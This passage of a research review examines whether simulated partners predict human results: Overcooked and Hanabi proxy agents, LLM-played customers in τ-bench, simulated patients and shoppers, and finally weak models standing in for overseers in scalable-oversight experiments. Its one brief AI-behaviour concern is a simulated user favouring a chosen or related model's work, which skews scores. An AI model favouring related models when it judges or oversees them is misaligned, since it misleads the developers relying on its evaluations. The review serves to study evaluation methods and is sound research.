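Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come largely from unfamiliar positions and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. This conclusion is well supported in Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank by 87%, and in Counter Circuit, where it shrank by 58%. In Coordination Ring it shrank by only 40%, although the cross-play score doubled. The saved positions came from games between the same agents that met in the final test. The experiment therefore identifies a cause of failure, but it does not show that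 varied starting positions would prepare an agent for a partner who leads it to positions outside the saved set.

Real teammates do lead agents into situations that simulated ones rarely create. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents published by Carroll's team, including the clone-trained ones. When they put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even in the simplest kitchen. A clone trained on a handful of games would rarely scatter plates, so the proxy test did not reveal this failure.

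Earlier high scores with a human proxy may therefore show that an agent copes with unusual positions, but be only weak evidence that it understands its partner. Carroll and colleagues had considered this possibility, suggesting that a clone might be a good training partner only because its play is erratic, not because it resembles people. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population had not helped. But the success of fictitious co-play, which trains with 32 untrained partners and no human data, makes it more plausible.

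The new version of the game tests for understanding. Agents see only part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see which soup to cook. Varied starts are no longer enough there. In one layout, agents with the usual training scored 145 when paired with themselves and −81 when paired with other agents (serving the wrong soup loses points). With varied starts, they scored 161 and −55. Fictitious co-play averaged 46 points or fewer in cross-play on all six new layouts. All these tests paired agents with other agents, so we don't know how well people would do with them.

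Both kinds of failure can also occur with experts. The problem seen in the original kitchens arises in YRC-Bench when the expert hands back control in a position that is new to the novice. Starting training from positions where experts have left off is an easy remedy, provided that the simulated expert leaves the novice in the same sorts of positions as a real one. The harder problem, seen in the new layouts, arises when an expert knows something the novice doesn't and can convey it only by acting.

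### Proxy rankings and human rankings

More than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study coordination with new partners, according to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Some of the recent ones tested the same methods with a human proxy and with people, and each of these introduced a new way to train an agent:

- Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, trained a model that can imitate many cooperative partners. During training, an adversary searches this model for partners who play well with their own copies but badly with the agent. They call the method GOAT.
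- Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, created varied partners by penalizing them for entering certain positions, so that each has to find another way to do the job. Their name for this is SBC.
- Zhang and colleagues trained both the partners and the agent in a large number of computer-generated kitchens. Their method, CECP, had never encountered the five standard kitchens before the test, whereas most of its rivals had trained in them.

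The table adds the two older studies. "First" means the highest score.

| Study | People | Ranking with the proxy | Ranking with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues (2019) | 60 | Clone-trained first, well ahead of self-play and population training | Clone-trained first overall, but roughly level with the best rival in two of five kitchens |
| Strouse and colleagues (2021) | 114 | Fictitious co-play first; clone-trained ahead of self-play | Fictitious co-play first; clone-trained and population play about equal; self-play last |
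| Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) | 40 | GOAT first in both kitchens | GOAT first in one kitchen; no significant difference from GAMMA, an earlier method, in the other |
| Kang and colleagues (2026) | 40 | SBC first in all five kitchens | SBC first in all five kitchens |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 73 | CECP first on average over five kitchens | CECP first in both kitchens tested |

In every study, the method that did best with the proxy also did best, or tied for best, with people. The studies each compared three to seven methods, so this would be very unlikely if proxy scores were unrelated to human scores.

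The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the researchers' own method won in every study. Suppose that results with the proxy were unrelated to results with people, and that each of 100 new methods had an even chance of coming first in each test. About 25 would come first in both. If only those 25 were published, the literature would show perfect agreement. Publication is surely less selective than that, but a method that wins with the proxy and loses with people is much less likely to be published than one that wins with both.

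Comparisons that the researchers had less reason to care about are more informative. The clone-trained agent was the new method in 2019 but only a rival in 2021, and it beat self-play with both simulated and real partners in both studies. The tie in the GOAT study is also informative, because it went against the researchers' interest. GOAT was significantly ahead of GAMMA in Counter Circuit with the proxy, but its lead was no longer significant with people. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both methods were close to the best possible score there. People may also have made up for GAMMA's weaknesses, as they seem to have done for the self-play agents in 2019. Or the study may have been too small to detect the difference, with 40 people who each played six rounds, one per method. In the more complicated kitchen, where players could choose between two ingredients, GOAT's lead was large enough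 to detect, and it scored 38% more than the previous best method.

The quality of the baselines is another reason for caution. Gessler and colleagues and Kang and colleagues each trained ten agents by plain self-play in Forced Coordination, using the same family of algorithms. In both studies, the agents scored about 200 when paired with themselves, but when paired with one another they averaged 138 in the first study and 10 in the second. A baseline's performance with other partners can therefore depend heavily on training details that its self-play score does not reveal. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method separately for each environment but ran earlier methods as published. A new method that has been tuned more carefully than its baselines may beat them with both simulated teammates and people because of that tuning, and the agreement between the two tests would not reveal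 this.

A developer usually needs to know more than which policy performs best. The second-best policy may be cheaper to run, or the choice may be between two versions of one policy. Several of the comparisons in the table had lopsided results, so they provide little evidence about whether a proxy could identify the better of two closely matched policies. In the two cases where the results with people were close, the proxy had predicted a clear lead. The checks described later include statistics for comparing whole rankings.

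### When people's preferences differ from the score

Testing an agent with a human proxy gives a team score, but it cannot show whether people would want to work with the agent again. Strouse and colleagues asked their participants after every two games which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams made about the same number of deliveries with the clone-trained agent as with the agent from population play, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003), which the score alone would not have shown.

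Conversely, fictitious co-play delivered far more soups than the clone-trained agent, but people's preference for it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), partly because there were fewer ratings than games, which made the preference test less sensitive. But in two kitchens, people sometimes reported preferring other agents even when fictitious co-play delivered at least as many soups.

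The participants' comments suggest that the score doesn't fully capture what people want in a partner. Some complained of partners that got stuck until the person moved out of their way. One participant, who moved more slowly than the agents, liked partners that would accept tomatoes and plates instead of working alone. An agent that ignores a slow partner and does everything itself can score well and still be unpleasant to work with.

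In both 2026 studies, the agent with the best scores also got the best ratings. Kang and colleagues asked people to rate how smoothly each game had gone, and SBC had the highest rating as well as the fewest collisions per delivery. People rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less of a hindrance than the other agents. The most productive agent was also the favourite in 2021. The clearest disagreement between ratings and scores involved two agents with similar scores, and a developer choosing between such agents would look for something besides the score to decide.

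Collisions with a proxy are also easy to count and could serve as a rough substitute for asking people, but none of these studies checked whether they predict people's ratings. Two agents that collide equally often may annoy people to different degrees. This omission matters more for experts. A cook who dislikes a partner still has to finish a one-minute game, whereas an operator tired of needless alerts can start to ignore them. The operator's dislike would then lower the score, but only in a long enough test with real operators.

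### Hanabi proxies under lock and key

The Overcooked proxies came from a few games per kitchen, and anyone with a copy can tune an agent to them. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) addressed both weaknesses. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from an online community and built four proxies, two for each number of players.

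They started with behaviour cloning, but it was inadequate even with this much data. In this version of Hanabi, a team that makes three mistakes loses all its points, so a clone that plays badly in an unfamiliar position can reduce the team's score to zero. When the clones played with copies of themselves, 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games ended with a score of zero.

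Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained the clones further by reinforcement learning, in games with copies of themselves. Unrestricted training of this kind would have led them to invent their own conventions, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from the clone:

loss = (1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(clone ‖ proxy)

L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which is lower when the proxy plays better, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proxy's probabilities for the next move are from the clone's. If the clone chooses between two moves with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the proxy changes these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.15. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.78. The penalty stays mild as long as the proxy still makes each of the clone's moves fairly often, but becomes severe when it almost stops making one of them.

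After this training, fewer than 1% of games ended with a score of zero. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, close to the human average of 23.4 in the games the researchers released. The three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2, compared with 23.3 for people, so they are noticeably weaker than the players they represent.

To test how closely the proxies resemble people, the researchers first paired them with the original clones. These teams either coordinated very well or failed completely, and many three-player games seem to have ended with a score of zero. The successes suggest that the extra training preserved the clones' conventions, but this test compared the proxies with clones rather than with people. The researchers also measured how much the proxies knew, on average, about a card when they played it, and how often they gave a hint when they could. Both averages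 were nearly identical to those in the human games, though players with quite different strategies could have the same averages.

The most informative test used human games that the clones had not been trained on. The two-player proxies' most probable move matched the person's move in 63% of cases, and the person's move was among their top two in 82%. With three players, the most probable move matched in 43% or 44% of cases. The proxies were much more skilled than the clones but slightly less like people. Where a difference was reported, the clones predicted people's moves better by three to eight percentage points. The test covers only positions that people reached with other people, and an unfamiliar AI teammate will create different ones.

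Dizdarević and colleagues do not release the proxies, to keep developers from tuning their agents to them. A team entering the challenge can train its agent on 3,079 published human games. It registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games against the proxies, which stay on the organizers' server. The results go on a public leaderboard. These rules prevent a team from trying hundreds of versions and reporting the best, although the top scores on a long leaderboard will still be somewhat inflated by selection among teams.

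The first entries were the organizers' own baselines:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.0 | not tested |
| Trained with a clone of the released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play (self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions) | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone of the released games, improved like the proxies | 12.8 | 14.0 |
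| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, with a description of the players' conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the description | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, so its scores are less certain, but the ranking still changes a great deal with the number of players. The language model with the conventions ranked seventh of nine with two players and first of eight with three. Fictitious co-play, which did best with human partners in the 2021 Overcooked study, ranked third with two players, seven points behind the leader, and sixth with three. A ranking from one game, or one version of a game, poorly predicts the ranking in another, even when the proxies come from the same community and the same procedure.

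Another result shows why restricted access matters. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with a clone built from the full collection of human games, which other teams cannot obtain. In two-player games it scored 22.6, close to the 22.8 that the proxies score with each other and more than three points above the same method with the released games. Some of this improvement must come from modelling how people play more accurately, but some may come from fitting the proxies, which began as clones built from the same data, and only a test with people could separate the two effects.

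The challenge includes an optional second part, in which agents predict people's moves in games they have not seen. The plain clone was the best predictor among the two-player entries, although it scored worst as a teammate. The agent trained with a clone was among the worst predictors but came second as a teammate. Predicting people and playing well with their stand-ins are different skills. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on move prediction as evidence that the proxies are realistic partners.

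The challenge has no results with human partners for any of these agents. Dizdarević and colleagues call direct play between people and the proxies the ultimate validation and leave it to future work. The proxies respond to earlier events in a game, so they may detect that a partner is using different conventions, but they do not learn from one game to the next as people do. They also represent players who have studied one family of conventions, and a casual player may need a different kind of partner. A useful first test with people would compare off-belief learning with the agent trained on the released games. Their scores with the proxies in two-player games differ by only 1.6 points, and people's ability to adapt could easily reverse that difference.

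## Do language models that play users give the same scores as people?

The Hanabi proxies have yet to play with people, but researchers have compared simulated and real users of AI assistants several times, most recently with a language model playing the user. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about simulated experts, because users are seldom experts. Like an overseer, a customer can approve or refuse what the agent proposes and decide when the conversation ends, but customers usually can't check whether the agent did its job correctly.

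### How τ-bench works

Two of the comparisons use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer service tasks for AI agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives the company's rules and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees.

In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, is in debt and sad, and says little. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle, which saves $54.04, and not make the exchange, which would save $41.64.

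The conversation can take any course, because the score depends almost entirely on its result:

reward = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and otherwise 0. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the two amounts. An agent that returns the right bottle but forgets to mention $41.64 gets nothing. On the other hand, an agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's rules and still gets full marks.

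This scoring works only if each instruction has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote any ambiguous instruction until the simulated customer's choices always led to the same database. They acknowledge that using one particular agent for the trials could introduce a bias. The process also tuned the instructions to a language model's reading of them, which may differ from people's.

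Yao and colleagues list other weaknesses of their simulated customer. It may not know the shop's rules, and it can reason badly. In one conversation, it accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether the lamp had the required features. They argue that real customers also make such mistakes and that a good agent should cope with them. That is a fair defence of the task, but the score will be accurate only if real customers make these mistakes about as often as the simulated one does.

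According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a later version called τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as people do when technical support asks them to change a setting. This makes the customer more like a partner who shares control, but both comparisons with people used the original tasks.

### Changing the customer and keeping the agent

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of customer model therefore changed the agent's score by almost nine points. The agent may have scored highest with Sonnet 4.5 because that model is more capable or because it had seen the tasks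 in training, but the researchers could not tell which.

They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and were divided into three age groups. Participants from the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English, who numbered only 22.

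Each person carried out four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, Seshadri and colleagues ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that these would not influence how people behaved.

On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50.0% of the time with the simulated customer. A fair estimate is therefore that simulation inflated the score by about five points. The 50.0% average follows from the mix of tasks, which had equal numbers at success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% with the simulated customer. The 67% to 76% reported above is not comparable with the 45.2% because it covers all 115 tasks, and the 18 contain a larger share of difficult ones.

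### Averages that match and tasks that do not

As with simulated experts, the average scores can be similar even when the simulation is far off on particular tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones with simulated customers, but on 40% of hard tasks and 60% of easy ones with people. With equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, the average is 50% in both cases, but the simulation is off by 20 points for both kinds of task.

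Seshadri and colleagues measure this with a calibration error, adapted from a statistic for checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_i w_i · |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, s_i is its rate with simulated customers at that level, and w_i is the level's share of the human conversations. The sum runs over the six levels. A simulation that predicted the success rate at every level perfectly would score zero, and the one in the example scores 20 points.

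| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Speakers of Standard American English and the simulated customer had almost the same average (50.6% against 50.0%), so nearly all of the 11.7-point error for this group came from errors that cancelled out in the average. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulated average itself was off by more than ten points.

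The largest errors for the American participants were at two levels. With them, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. The first figure needs some caution, because when simulated success is zero, any error has to look like an underestimate. Five runs are also too few to rule out bad luck. An agent that would succeed at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, and some of the "0%" tasks were probably of this kind. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 30.8 points, but a fresh set of simulated runs would probably have made it smaller.

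Chance also adds to the calibration error, because the formula counts every deviation as positive. With 40 people and four tasks each, even a perfect simulation would have an error of four or five points. The errors for single age groups and countries are therefore less certain than they look. For the two American dialects, with at least 100 people each, chance has a smaller effect and could not explain a difference of 8.6 points.

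### Which people does the simulated customer resemble?

The gap in the agent's success between the two dialect groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between the countries were not significant.

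Seshadri and colleagues recruited only White speakers of one dialect and only Black speakers of the other, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, a company that tested this agent only with the simulated customer would expect a 50% success rate and would have no sign that one group of customers was getting much worse service.

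Changing the instructions given to the simulated customer reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. The simulated customer used polite words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39.2% of its messages, about twice as often as people, so the researchers told it to use them sparingly. The error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these changes in error may be noise, since the researchers sorted the tasks into difficulty levels again after each new instruction, and the one about politeness moved 11 of the 18 tasks to another level. Without results from real people, a developer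 would not have known which instructions had helped.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would mostly work on the agent's own mistakes, even though the agent may need to get better at noticing when a customer has misunderstood.

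### Thirty-one simulated customers

Two months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which they have since revised. (They are a different team from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who tested six simulated users on real sessions.) They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 shop and airline tasks, with three people for each task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

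To score each simulated customer, they built a "User-Sim Index" with six components, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- **Communication style**, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- **Information pattern**, or how much the customer reveals and how early.
- **Clarification**, which covers questions and expressions of doubt.
- **Reaction to errors**, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
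- **Outcome calibration**, which is 100 minus a calibration error like the one above.
- **Evaluation**, or how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's.

The index is the plain average of the six. For the four kinds of behaviour, Zhou, Sun and colleagues count features of the messages and compare the simulated customer's figure M with the human figure H:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

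GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity to people on politeness is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Equal percentages would give a similarity of 100.

The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7, which is a better standard than 100 because no group of people behaves exactly like another.

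Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% with one. In one exchange about an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode. A participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and then had trouble identifying the order. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same question in complete sentences and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. Its conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

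By contrast, four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation gave success rates below the human figure. The researchers think these models were bad at following the task instructions, which seems likely because none had an index score above 67.2. A low success rate is therefore not evidence that a simulated customer is realistically difficult.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Higher general ability went with a higher index only in the GPT family. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, 13 points more than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives some of the results.

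| Customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

The calibration errors in the right-hand column are more encouraging than the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the agent's success at different levels of difficulty as well as another group of people did, though it behaved less like a person than most of the other models. GPT-5.1 was among the most lifelike but predicted success much worse. The errors are uncertain by one to four points, so small differences between models mean little, but the index is clearly a poor guide for someone who wants only to predict a success rate, and the calibration error is more useful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues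 call the index a summary and recommend reporting its components separately.

The researchers also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded, and the answers often disagreed with τ-bench's reward. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers take this as evidence that the reward misses much of what matters to people, which is true of cases in which an agent rightly refuses a request. Errors that an earlier audit found in some of the tasks may also account for part of the disagreement. Another possible reason for the 70.6% figure is that participants missed the agent's mistakes. A customer who is told that an exchange has gone through may be satisfied even if the agent exchanged the wrong item. This possibility matters most for oversight, because an overseer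 has to notice errors that a satisfied customer would miss.

The study may have made people look more orderly than real customers are, because participants were playing a role and had nothing of their own at stake. The researchers also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had not played the role properly or had filled in the survey carelessly. In a check of 51 conversations, this filter rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If the filter tended to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, the index understates the difference between simulated and human customers.

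### Does simulation make agents look better or worse?

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, whereas Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that it usually inflates success. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first covers only the hardest tasks and the second is an average over all tasks. On average, the simulated customer in Seshadri and colleagues' study also made the agent look better, by about five points for the American participants.

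We can't use the calibration errors, 11.9 in one study and 15.1 in the other, to tell which study found the larger problem or to infer an improvement, because the methods differed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues divided the tasks into five levels instead of six, based the levels on the average over all their simulated customers, and used a much newer agent.

Both patterns would appear if simulated customers were more cooperative and less varied than people. Cooperation raises the average score. A lack of variety pushes the success rate on each task towards 0% or 100%, because a customer who behaves in much the same way every time will keep hitting or avoiding the same obstacle. Among people, someone will usually find a way round an obstacle, and someone else will get stuck on an easy task. This is only a possible explanation, but a medical study did find this lack of variety.

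### People and simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied a setting in which the user makes the final decision. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

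The researchers randomly assigned people to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search. They also gave the cases directly to the three models. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times about each case.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
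|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who consulted a model were no better at choosing a course of action than those who used their usual sources, and they were worse at naming medical conditions. Tests with simulated patients gave more realistic results than testing the model alone, at least for naming conditions, but a developer who relied on them would still have greatly overestimated the benefit to the public.

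The simulation was also bad at predicting which cases people would find difficult. If its predictions had been perfect, people would have scored ten points higher on cases where simulated patients scored ten points higher. People actually scored only two to three points higher on the course of action, depending on the model, and no higher on the conditions. These estimates come from ten cases per model and are very uncertain, but none is close to ten points.

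For 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, the simulated patients chose the best course of action in all ten conversations or in none, while real people given the same cases made different choices from one another. Two of them described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. If simulated patients nearly always describe a case the same way, they will seldom reveal that small changes in wording can produce opposite advice.

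People lost information at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something needed for the right answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34.0% were right, compared with 38.7% of those that people finally listed, so people could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones.

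Of the evidence on users, this comes closest to oversight, because the person has to decide which of an AI system's suggestions to accept. Telling GPT-4o to act as if it had no medical knowledge evidently did not reproduce a layperson's difficulty with that decision. GPT-4o may still have recognized the right answer when another model suggested it. A simulated overseer could have the same fault if its developer tells a capable model to act like a less capable person.

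Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Newer models may communicate better with people, though the researchers doubt that higher medical test scores alone would close the gap. They added the simulated patients after registering their study plan, so this part was exploratory.

### When simulated users are good enough

Despite their results, Zhou, Sun and colleagues defend simulated users for running fast, repeatable experiments and comparing models broadly. The first use is hard to dispute. In 2024, the simulated customer added 23 cents to the price of each τ-bench shop task, while participants in Seshadri's study needed about ten minutes per task. At £12 an hour, a typical rate for such studies, human participants are roughly ten times as expensive, not counting the time spent recruiting them. Their speed makes simulated users useful for finding obvious faults before testing with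 people. But Seshadri and colleagues blamed the simulated customer alone for 40% of the failures they read, so a developer should read the conversations before changing the agent.

Simulated users can repeat the same task many times, which is useful because an agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. Yao and colleagues measure this consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in *all* of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. This would be hard to measure with human users, because someone who did the same task eight times would learn from each attempt.

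Repeating a conversation with one simulated customer shows only how consistently the agent deals with that customer. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task with the simulated customer and always fails at another. Its average success rate is 50%, and so is its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at a task in all eight attempts. If real customers are more varied and the agent succeeds with half of them on each task, the average is still 50%, but pass^8 falls to 0.4%. A simulation that gets the average right can therefore make an agent look far more reliable than it is.

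Neither τ-bench study shows whether simulated customers rank *agents* correctly, because people in each study worked with only one agent. The best evidence on this comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. One assistant was a standard model, and another received a description of the user. The other two had extra training on people's preferences, either pooled or matched to the individual. People preferred the two with extra training, with little difference between them. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using the profile that person had provided two years earlier.

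The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the assistants. They were much worse at predicting an individual's preferences, and fell far short of the consistency of people's own judgements. They also talked about different topics, varied much less than real users, and were influenced more by an assistant's position on the screen. These faults evidently had little effect on the overall ranking, perhaps because many of them affected all four assistants equally. But this is only one ranking of four assistants, based on preference rather than success at a task. The assistants with extra training gave longer and more flattering answers. If GPT-4o shares people's liking for such answers, the simulation could get this ranking right and still fail where tastes differ.

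A simulated user can also favour one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse a chosen agent's errors, and this changed the agents' scores and ranks. The same bias could arise without an instruction if a model favours the work of a related model, so it is safer to compare agents using simulated users from several model families. An agent trained with a simulated user may also overfit to it, learning behaviour that works with the simulator but not with people.

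A more favourable study shows that how well simulated users can replace people depends on the level of detail a developer needs. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, recorded 40 people shopping with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave a language model each person's profile and the same tasks. The simulated shoppers gave similar feedback on the assistant's design, and their decisions to buy or not matched people's well, with an F1 score of 0.9. (F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the model predicted.) But only about 2% chose the same product as the person they represented. The F1 score can also overstate the match on buying, because if 82% of people had bought something, a simulated shopper who always bought would have scored 0.9 as well.

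The data therefore support using simulated users to find faults and distinguish agents that differ clearly, but not to predict the success rate with the public or show that an agent serves different groups equally well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then asking people to complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. The participants should include the groups that will use the agent. With only 18 tasks and about 220 Americans, Seshadri and colleagues found an 11-point difference between speakers of two dialects, a difference their simulated customer could not have revealed.

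## Can one AI model stand in for the overseer of another?

Developers cannot easily test how well people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. The systems of most concern do not exist yet, and when people judge an existing system that outperforms them, it is difficult to tell whether they judged correctly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about new oversight methods, which are by definition for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so it is hard to verify that a method has worked.

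*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines "scalable oversight" as the supervision of systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. To study it by analogy, researchers choose a task with known answers, create a smaller gap in ability between the overseer and the system, and check the overseer's verdicts against the answers. The overseer may be a person who lacks some of the knowledge or, more cheaply, a weaker AI model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as letting "a weaker system" supervise a stronger one, which covers small models as well as people. Experiments with two models give direct evidence about simulated overseers, but only a comparison with people can show whether the results hold for human overseers.

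### A weak model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows. They worked with OpenAI models whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million, and followed the same steps for each task:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. The small model plays the human overseer.
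2. They trained a larger model, the "student", on these labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out what it could do with perfect supervision.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy with perfect supervision 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

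| Task | Share recovered with plain training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
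| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, so the method can work. But it worked worst on the third task, which is the closest to current oversight. That task is to build a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer and that developers use to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their reward models, so they could not tell whether the improvement would carry over to the chatbot.

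Part of the problem is that students copy their supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student is then right on 70% of the questions and agrees with the supervisor on 78%. A model that was also right on 70%, but whose errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, would agree with it on only 54%. Burns and colleagues often found that agreement was noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is a sign of copying.

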